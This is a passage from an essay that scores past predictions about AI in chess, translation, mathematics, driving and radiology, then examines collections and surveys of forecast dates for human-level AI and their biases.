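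A stricter scorer would count Simon and Newell's prediction as fulfilled only in 2026, 58 years later than they predicted. That May, an OpenAI language model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem resolved by such a model, as Williams recounts. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. Even these cases don't clearly fit the word "discover", because people had posed the most famous of the problems.

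Slightly earlier, in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. Levent Alpöge's proof, found with Claude, covers both the original hypothesis and a broader version, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). Independent checks of the Lean code took only a day. Williams adds that mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so people may also have been close to an answer.

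Hardly anyone had expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that one might come in 2050, 24 years later than it did, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao's view was common among mathematicians, so the mistake reflects informed opinion generally more than skepticism.

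The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known skeptic about machines and mathematical insight. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he extended J. R. Lucas's argument based on Gödel sentences and concluded that human mathematicians do not establish mathematical truth by following any algorithm they could know to be sound. He also argued that understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate.

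The Riemann proof doesn't refute this. A Lean proof is a text that obeys fixed rules. A simple program could list every possible text in order of length, check each one, and eventually reach any proof that exists, including this one. That would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the Gödel argument is about what a procedure could ever prove, however long it took. To challenge Penrose on his own terms, a machine would need to match mathematicians in judging truths beyond any fixed set of rules, such as whether to accept a new axiom.

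Many readers took a simpler lesson from Penrose, that computers would never do mathematics requiring deep insight. The 2026 proofs refute that. They also weaken the case for his wider theory, because the ability to find difficult proofs was one of the most impressive things that non-computable insight seemed to explain. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose describes a chess position in which Deep Thought threw away an easy draw by capturing a rook, and he takes the blunder as a sign that it did not understand the game. By the same reasoning, machine successes should count as evidence of understanding.

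Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. But Williams reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either.

### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would find hard. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004, the US defense research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the most successful vehicle covered less than eight miles.

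Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people on board who could take over. Levy and Murnane were wrong to offer the left turn as a task people would keep. They can still defend their sentence on a narrow reading, since nobody wrote down a complete set of rules. Engineers instead combined rules with detailed maps and networks that learn from examples.

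Companies then made the opposite mistake. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service by 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. Elon Musk promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human intervention by the end of 2017, and said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

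Brin's forecast came closest. Waymo, Google's sister company, gave selected families rides in 2017 with an employee at the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. His forecast was three years too early, or on time if supervised rides count. Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended Cruise's permit. Nearly six years after Musk's deadline, no company has close to a million robotaxis.

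In late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers every day in American and Chinese cities. Their operators choose the areas they serve and keep staff on call to help a car that gets stuck. None of the taxis will take a passenger everywhere a human driver would.

### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Two months earlier, the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel had predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work, but they gave no firm date.

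Doubters replied at the time that reading images was only part of a radiologist's job. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, summed up their view in what became a slogan: AI would not replace radiologists, but radiologists who used AI would replace those who did not. The prediction is hard to score because it has no deadline and its second half would be true of almost any useful tool.

Hinton's advice was bad. A doctor who began radiology training in the United States in 2017 would have finished around 2022, when hospitals were short of radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programs had offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology training positions that year, and the *New York Times* found that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.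 He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

The narrower forecast did better. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI helped decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do and found more cancers. But the trial tested doctors working with AI on one kind of scan, whereas Hinton had predicted that AI would do better than the doctors. That had not happened across the specialty by his five-year deadline in 2021, and radiologists were still in charge of reading scans when the ten-year version came due in November 2026.

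### The size and direction of the errors

In forecasts from the 1950s, optimists missed by decades on chess, translation and new theorems. They have so far missed by only years on driving and radiology, but not enough time has passed since 2016 for a forecast made then to miss by 30 years. Later forecasters may also have been more careful or closer to the event. Hinton's five-year forecast and Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis are censored, meaning that the predicted events have not happened yet and the errors are still growing.

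Skeptics failed outright when they said that something would never happen, or that one kind of machine could not do it. Translation is the clearest case, and others are the left turn and Hofstadter's view of chess. Skeptics did well over short periods. David Levy won his ten-year chess bet, and ALPAC was right about the immediate prospects for machine translation. Skeptics who gave dates could also be wrong by a decade or more, as Levy was about international masters.

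Forecasters with good reasons were not always right. Bar-Hillel identified the main obstacle to translation more accurately than Dostert did, but his conclusion was false. The optimists of the 1950s were right that computers could eventually do these tasks, though they had little idea how.

### Moravec's paradox and the order of success

Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

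Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so efficient that people do not notice how much work they involve. People find abstract reasoning hard because it evolved recently and they are not very good at it, so a machine can match them with much less computation.

If Moravec's observation predicts the order in which machines master tasks, chess and mathematics should have come early, driving and radiology late, and translation somewhere in between. Chess fits, but it is weak confirmation because programs already played it well when Moravec was writing. Mathematics, the most abstract of the five tasks, does not fit. Passengers were riding in driverless taxis five years before a machine reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and six years before the Riemann proof. Translation did come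 after chess, but machines matched professional translators before they matched research mathematicians.

Radiology is mixed evidence for the paradox. Computers learned to spot particular abnormalities fairly quickly, although this is perception, which should be hard for them under the paradox. The rest of the job, including advising other doctors and performing procedures, has been harder to automate. A defender of the paradox can also point out that driving a taxi along marked roads is much easier than what a toddler does in a cluttered room. That is fair, but it means the paradox is a better guide to household robots than to these five tasks.

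Another explanation is that some tasks make it easier for a system to practice and learn from its mistakes. Every chess game gives a program a clear result, and the proof checker Lean rejects every faulty proof. Translation systems can learn from vast numbers of human translations. Driving and radiology also offer plenty of examples, but the rare errors can kill someone. This helps explain why AI improved so suddenly at mathematics once language models could write proofs. But it is easy to find a rule that fits five cases after the fact, and this one does not explain why driverless taxis came before Olympiad gold.

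None of these forecasters predicted the order in which computers actually managed these tasks. Simon and Newell made the same ten-year forecast for chess and for proving an important theorem. Dreyfus ranked formal problems as easier for computers than everyday language. He was right about chess but wrong about research mathematics. According to Muehlhauser, Claude Shannon agreed with Pierce at the 1961 panel that long calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgment and insight were "unusually difficult". This was the best of the early guesses, but it did not rank the four harder tasks.

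Bar-Hillel expected technical prose to be easier than literature. Ferstler and colleagues recorded preferences that suggest literature is still a weak point. In the 2025 contest, however, Kocmi and colleagues found literary texts the easiest for machines and speech the hardest. Their English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, which may be less demanding than a prizewinning novel.

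### Ability and use

A machine may be able to do a task long before many people rely on it. Forecasters often didn't distinguish between ability and use. Musk's million robotaxis required factories, permits and customers as well as a car that could drive itself. In his remark about training radiologists, Hinton assumed that hospitals would stop needing them once software could read scans. Mousa cites an estimate that radiologists spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images, so even perfect image-reading software would leave most of the job. AI use has grown alongside the number of radiology jobs. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, about 48% of respondents used AI, up from 20% in 2018.

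Millions of people relied on free online machine translation years before it approached professional quality. In 1962, Bar-Hillel had argued that using lower-quality translations would waste money. He assumed that translating a page of Russian science would cost about £2, whether a human or a machine did it, and that 100 scientists would read the page. Each would need six minutes to read the human translation and twelve to read the machine translation. At £1 an hour, the extra reading time would cost £10 in total.

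The calculation depends heavily on the number of readers. By his figures, each reader of the machine's version loses a tenth of a pound, and a free machine translation would be cheaper for any page with fewer than 20 readers. He thought a fall in the machine's price to £1 would make little difference. Poor translation became useful because it became almost free. Zouhar and colleagues now pay about 20 cents to translate a thousand short passages, and an email or a menu usually has just one reader.

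In chess, by contrast, computers have been far stronger than any person for about two decades, but people still compete for the world championship because they value the contest itself. In mathematics the gap may close quickly. Yates suggests that producing proofs may no longer be a significant bottleneck for mathematicians.

These five tasks are well known partly because someone was badly wrong about them, so they can't show how often either side is wrong. Choosing different tasks would also change the balance. Adding household robots would make optimists look worse. Adding Go would do the same to skeptics, because in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the game, and it took nineteen.

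The table lists the main forecasts as of December 2026. "Too early" means the predicted date came before the event, and "so far" marks errors that are still growing.

| Task | Forecaster and year | Claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer champion by 1968 | 1997 | 29 years too early |
| Chess | David Levy, 1968 | No program beats Levy in a match by 1978 | Correct | None |
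| Chess | David Levy, 1976 | No international master before about 2000 | Grandmaster strength in 1988 | About 12 years too late |
| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Wrong in 1997 | No date given |
| Translation | Dostert, 1954 | Machine translation in important areas by 1959 | Weather bulletins in 1977, most ordinary text by about 2024 | 18 or 65 years too early |
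| Translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No fully automatic, high-quality translation in the foreseeable future | Held for decades | No date given |
| Translation | Bar-Hillel, 1962 | Machines will never approach qualified translators | Wrong by about 2024 | No date given |
| Translation | ALPAC, 1966 | No machine translation of general scientific text in immediate prospect | Correct | None |
| Mathematics | Simon and Newell, 1958 | Important new theorem by 1968 | Robbins conjecture in 1996, famous problems in 2026 | 28 or 58 years too early |
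| Mathematics | Penrose, 1989 and 1994 | Mathematical understanding is not computation | Not tested by finding proofs | No date given |
| Mathematics | Tao, 2026 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis perhaps in 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too late |
| Driving | Frank Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Rules for a left turn across traffic are hard to imagine | Public driverless taxis in 2020 | No date given |
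| Driving | Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars by 2017 | Supervised rides in 2017, driverless in 2020 | 0 or 3 years too early |
| Driving | Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in service by 2021 | Ford closed the venture in 2022 | About 5 years too early so far |
| Driving | Musk, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Not yet | About 6 years too early so far |
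| Radiology | Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Not across the specialty | About 5 years too early so far, on the first date |
| Radiology | Langlotz, late 2010s | AI will not replace radiologists | Correct so far | No date given |

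## Collections of published dates for human-level AI

A researcher can collect every published date for human-level AI and study them together to avoid relying on famous cases. Luke Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for AI predictions, and the two searchers found 257 made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed the collection in 2012. Only 95 gave anything like a date for human-level AI.

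Few of the 95 simply named a year, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single "median" date. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, lists the rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a survey, he took the median expert's answer.
- For a prediction of partial AI or of superintelligence with no other date, he used the date as given.

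These rules can make a large difference. The first rule would turn John McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" into 2229, about two centuries after 2027, which was suggested earlier as a possible even-odds date. Armstrong also had to decide whether a phrase such as "during this century" described a range or a deadline, and he invited readers to make their own estimates.

### Always twenty years away

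Of the 95 forecasts in the collection, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, which gives some support to the old joke that it is always twenty years away. A cynical explanation is that a date in this range is close enough to attract interest, but the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check it. Most forecasts still fell outside the range, and gaps of fifty years between forecasters were common.

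Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts did no better than amateurs. By their count, 21 of 62 expert forecasts and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical. They took this as a sign that both groups were guessing in the same way.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant unexplained expert intuition or reliance on other experts. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article, was counted as an expert.

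Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. He still maintained that experts are poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree widely, many of their past predictions were wrong, and psychologists have found that people rarely become good at tasks of this kind. One of the main reasons is that forecasters get almost no feedback. These are good reasons to distrust any single expert, but the middle of a group's forecasts can be useful even when most of them are far off.

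Armstrong then recounted the forecasts by occupation. AGI researchers, who work specifically on human-level AI, had a category of their own.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse" but still saw a tendency in every group except the last to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years. The tendency is slight among AI researchers outside AGI, because almost as many of them expected a wait of more than 75 years.

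Some forecasters have repeatedly placed human-level AI about 20 years away. I. J. Good's forecasts of 1959, 1962 and 1970 put it 20, 16 and 24 years away. Others have kept the same date as it came closer. Kurzweil has stayed with 2029 for the Turing test, and in 2025 Shane Legg remarked that his date of 2028 now meant a 50% chance within three years.

Repeating "twenty years" isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving will stay about twenty years away until it arrives. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. However, a forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance should lower their estimate after decades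 of waiting, unless progress gives a reason not to.

Recent expert forecasts also fit poorly with the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that over five years, expert forecasts moved from around mid-century toward the near term. If experts had always said twenty years, their predicted date would have moved five years later over that period.

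### Forecasters' own deaths

Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

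AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later revision of the collection, supports this finding. In it, the correlation between a forecaster's age and predicted wait for AI was −0.017, practically zero. If people predicted that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, older forecasters should have predicted shorter waits.

### What happens to skeptics

The analysis leaves out most skeptics because it covers only the 95 of 257 predictions that gave a date. Arguments such as "computers can't think because they don't have bodies" were excluded, as any prediction of "never" would be. The 162 excluded predictions did not necessarily all come from skeptics.

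Collections of published dates underrepresent skeptics most in the early decades. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, noted that the collection he studied had no forecast from before the 1990s that looked more than fifty years ahead. He called this partly an artifact, because early skeptics tended to declare AI impossible, while more recent ones seemed more likely to say "in a century or two", which gave him a date to plot. Someone looking only at his graph might think that hardly anyone doubted AI in the 1960s, when Mortimer Taube and Hubert Dreyfus were both publishing attacks on it.

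Skeptics who did give dates could still be left off charts of the forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala's main graph omits seven forecasts for years after 2100, including Armstrong's own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stands by. Grace later combined the forecasts with survey results in a chart that leaves out a 2012 forecast for the year 3012. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reproduced that chart.

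Cutting off a graph is reasonable if the reader knows about it, since one point at 3012 would squeeze all the others into a corner. But a median can include even skeptics who say "never", by counting their answers as later than every date. Adding 40 such answers to the 95 dates would move the median from the 48th earliest date to the 68th.

### The AI Impacts revision

AI Impacts, the research project where Grace worked, cut the collection from 95 forecasts to 65. It removed duplicates, surveys counted as one person's forecast, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few forecasts that the original search had missed.

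AI Impacts replaced Armstrong's single date for each statement with two. The first is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The second is the latest year in which it implies that AI is still less likely than not to exist. Many statements imply only one of these dates.

| Statement | More likely than not from | Less likely than not until |
|---|---|---|
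| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | No date | 2080 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | 3000 | No date |

The second reading lets the data include skeptics who gave a date. The original collection had counted a bet about whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction by Kurzweil, who bet that one would, but not as a prediction by Mitch Kapor, who bet against it. The first reading also has a weakness, shown in the last row. A person who is certain of AI by 3000 may well expect it by 2050, but the table can record only what the person said.

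The median date was 2037 on the first reading and 2033 on the second, so at least half the dates on either reading are still in the future. Nobody can yet calculate the final errors.

Six forecasts from before 1980 were all shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and all six would have done so with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. This calculation treats the six as independent, but by Muehlhauser's count, five forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, many of whom knew each other and shared the same hopes. The result is therefore less surprising than a 1.6% chance would be. The 1972 survey, which included more than ten times as many people, also found that they expected human-level AI to take much longer.

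The predicted wait for human-level AI was similar in forecasts from before and after 2000, and its correlation with the year of the forecast was only 0.13. But most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence about changes over a longer period.

### Why failed forecasts look short

By 2012, the dates of 15 forecasts in the original collection had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala found that these forecasts had predicted waits about as long as those in the whole collection, and concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors. AI Impacts rejects this inference because forecasts that predict short waits are the first to fail.

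AI Impacts illustrates this with a hypothetical example. Suppose that in 1980 one person predicts human-level AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, and that three new people make forecasts of the same lengths in each of 1990, 2000 and 2010. By the end of 2010, human-level AI has not arrived.

| Made in | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
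| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Open |
| 2000 | Failed | Open | Open |
| 2010 | Open | Open | Open |

Forecasters have not changed their habits at all. The twelve forecasts are split equally among waits of ten, twenty and thirty years, so the average wait is 20 years. The six failures are three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast, so their average wait is under 17 years. Failed forecasts should therefore have a shorter average wait than the whole collection even when forecasters' habits stay the same.

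If the failures and the whole collection match, forecasters' habits must have changed. To match the failures here, the whole collection would also need ten-, twenty- and thirty-year forecasts in the ratio 3:2:1. The forecasts from 1980 to 2000 include three of each, so the smallest 2010 group that would produce this ratio has six ten-year forecasts, three twenty-year forecasts and no thirty-year forecasts. The match that Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign of similarity would then mean that current forecasters were predicting much shorter waits than earlier forecasters did.

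The typical forecast in the collection put human-level AI around twenty years away, and the typical gap between forecasts was also around twenty years, so many of the longer forecasts were still open in 2012. The problem would disappear if the forecasts in each row were a century apart, because every old forecast would have come due before the next group made theirs.

Armstrong and Sotala may still have been right that forecasters' habits had changed little, and the direct comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 supports this. But the comparison isn't evidence that the recent forecasts are wrong, because a forecast that human-level AI was twenty years away could be wrong when made in 1960 and correct when made in 2010.

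### Who publishes a date

The people who publish dates probably expect AI sooner than their colleagues do. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests several reasons. People who expect AI within a decade have more reason to write about its effects than those who expect it in a century, and their books may interest publishers more. People also like to publish surprising opinions, which favors both very early and very late dates.

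Even a careful search can miss the later dates. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention AI. A collector who read all ten books would find an average date of about 2025, although the ten writers' average is 2050.

Collectors can also introduce bias. In one case, people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The original collection recorded the first answer as a forecast of 70 years and left out the other two.

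AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field. In forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. This gap could arise because optimists choose to work on AGI, but AI Impacts acknowledges that it could also arise because AGI researchers know more about the subject.

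Surveys help check whether published statements overrepresent striking opinions, because people answer surveys without needing one. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with published statements by similar people. Three surveys had medians 23, 11 and 7 years later than the statements, one had a median 2 years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts estimates that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than statements. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* found the same contrast between the 1972 survey and the original collection. The true difference could be larger, because people may publish a later year than the one they consider most likely.

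AI Impacts' overview *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that publication bias makes the median date less than a decade too early, and that selecting forecasters from optimistic groups makes it about two decades too early. Both estimates are rough guesses from small groups. The overview also warns that forecasters may have different events in mind. In one series of interviews, Pei Wang used "human-level AI" to mean a machine that processes information on roughly human principles, while Nils Nilsson used it to mean one that could do around 80% of human jobs.

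The collection is also not very diverse. Muehlhauser found that most of the forecasts in the revised version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), the 1990s futurists (18), and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created, and MIRI's contractors had searched for the forecasts. Muehlhauser thought that people from another network, such as machine learning researchers, might have found quite different ones. He himself came across several forecasts missing from the collection.

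The collections therefore give fairly good evidence that published dates are earlier than the dates AI researchers in general would give, but they don't show that published dates are earlier than human-level AI will actually arrive. If it arrives in 2033, the AGI researchers' median will have been exactly right and the other AI researchers' median 18 years too late, even though the AGI researchers were the less representative group. Correcting a published date for the estimated bias gives a better idea of what the field believed, but the field may have been wrong.

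### Collections from 2023 to 2026

More recent collectors have had the same trouble finding skeptics. The writer Jessica Taylor compiles AI predictions every year. A reader objected that *2023 in ai predictions* included mostly people who expected AI soon. Taylor replied that a long wait had seemed like the default view, so forecasts of one had not stood out, which is a clear example of the bias toward surprising opinions in a collector. Taylor also added some skeptics, including the economist Robin Hanson, whose estimate was "Centuries".

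Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025. Nine were too optimistic about AI, one was partly right, and two were skeptical. Of the two skeptics, Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of agreed tasks, while Taylor wrongly doubted that language models would solve a particular word puzzle. Taylor cautions that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists. Several of the predictions concern single milestones. For one, the forecaster gave only a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and OpenAI solved one about nine months after the deadline.

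Nearly three quarters of the later predictions in the list are for 2030 or earlier, so they don't cluster around twenty years away as the older ones did. But Taylor deliberately favors predictions that will come due soon. Some of the boldest have less than a month left. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026, and David Patterson saw "zero chance" of not having AI that could do all jobs by then. Both predictions look almost certain to fail, given how the newest models did on Epoch AI's own work.

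OpenAI, which has a strong incentive to promote AI, made the opposite mistake and was at least a year too cautious about mathematics. In 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis both came in 2026.

The largest recent collection is Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, an analysis for the technology research firm AIMultiple updated in November 2026. Dilmegani advertises 10,000 predictions, but only 18 are the views of individual researchers. More than 6,000 are survey participants' answers, and 3,900 come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* described an earlier version as an analysis of "thousands of expert opinions", but participants in prediction markets don't have to be experts.

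Dilmegani puts the arrival of AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. This is close to the forecasts of entrepreneurs and prediction markets, but earlier than those of most of the surveys, which give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2047 and 2061. Surveys supply the majority of the 10,000 predictions. Dilmegani also treats AGI and the "singularity" as the same event and lists Kurzweil under 2045. Kurzweil gives that date for the singularity, which he describes as a later transformation of civilization, and predicts human-level AI by 2029.

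## Surveys of AI researchers whose dates have come due

Most of the answers to the 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists can now be scored. Michie (1973) reported them in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*. Of the respondents, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the article gives little detail about the method, and Michie may not have run the poll.

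The researchers surveyed in 1972 were more cautious than the famous optimists. Herbert Simon had expected machines to be capable of any human work by 1980, but nearly three quarters of the respondents expected to wait until after 1992. Most were still too optimistic. The 20-year answers proved wrong in 1992 and the 50-year answers in 2022, because on both dates no system could do everything a capable adult can. Only the 42% who expected a longer wait can still be right, and they may have meant anything from 60 years to never.

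In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled distinguished researchers who had been named fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He asked when they expected superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Only the ten-year answer has come due, and the fellows were right to avoid it. Unlike most collections of published dates, the poll counted people who say "never". But "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500, and a fellow who chose it might still have seen a real chance of superintelligence arriving sooner.

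### The 2016 survey and its first scores

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. Most respondents were early in their careers, and the median career length was six years.

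The survey included 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems for top mathematics journals. Respondents estimated when milestones would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve them in less than a year if it chose to. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being feasible. The other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person answered for only four milestones, so each milestone has between 24 and 52 answers, although 352 people took the survey.

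Levermore (2023) scored the answers in February 2023. To allow for the extra year in the definition of "feasible", Levermore compared what labs had publicly achieved by then with what researchers had expected within five and a half years of the survey. Labs had reached ten milestones, and the researchers had expected about nine. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

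Levermore then tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too skeptical overall by moving all their dates. Making every wait one and a half times as long worsened the score to 0.26 in the post's summary, or 0.27 in its main text. Shortening every wait by the same factor gave 0.29.

Recalculating from the post's table also gives 0.21 for the researchers' actual dates. The later dates score 0.27 if chances below 10% count as zero, but Levermore describes rounding them up to 10%, which would give 0.24. The earlier dates score about 0.25, not 0.29. The actual dates do best in every version, but the differences are small for 32 questions.

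Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.22, so by this measure the researchers' views about which tasks were easier added almost nothing. Shuffling the dates among the milestones did worsen the score to 0.31, but Levermore shuffled them only once, which shows only that the researchers' order was better than one random order. Levermore also rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, which hurt their score when a milestone happened early. For example, a milestone with a 10% chance at five years and 50% at ten counted as 10%.

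Later in 2023, Alexander graded the same milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that the researchers' dates had been too early for six and too late for six. In Alexander's table, eleven milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier. Five of these had happened and six had not, which is close to the even split one would hope for. Six other milestones had happened ahead of their dates.

Alexander was especially impressed that the researchers had predicted AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it did. Levermore had judged in February that AI could not yet do this. The forecast also looks less impressive in other summaries of the survey. Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave AI only a 25% chance of doing it by 2026, and the predicted date was 2026 when Grace and her colleagues combined their answers with the other group's.

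### The ten-year questions in 2026

The ten-year probabilities came due in May and June 2026. If labs get an extra year to demonstrate what was feasible, as in Levermore's scoring, a milestone not reached by December 2026 could still count if it is reached by mid-2027. The table covers ten of the 32 milestones, including those with the most extreme forecasts. The dates and probabilities are the median answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

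| Milestone | Date with a 50% chance | Chance by mid-2026 | Outcome by December 2026 | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | Met in 2025 | 26 years too late |
| Routinely pose and prove theorems for top journals | 2066 | 5% | Probably met in 2026, but doubtful | About 40 years too late |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 1% | No known case | Not yet due |
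| Write simple, readable Python code | 2026 | 50% | Met in 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 50% | Met by about 2024 | About 1 year too early |
| Write a high-grade high-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | Met in 2023 | None |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 30% | Met in 2026, judging by a longer race | None |
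| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | 27.5% | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Late 2021 | 55% | Probably not met | About 5 years too early so far |
| Beat the best players at new *Angry Birds* levels | 2020 | 90% | No known win | About 6 years too early so far |

The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates, so hard that many entrants score close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek used a great deal of computing and didn't test the model under exam conditions, but AI systems solved much harder problems in 2026, so there is little doubt that the milestone has been reached.

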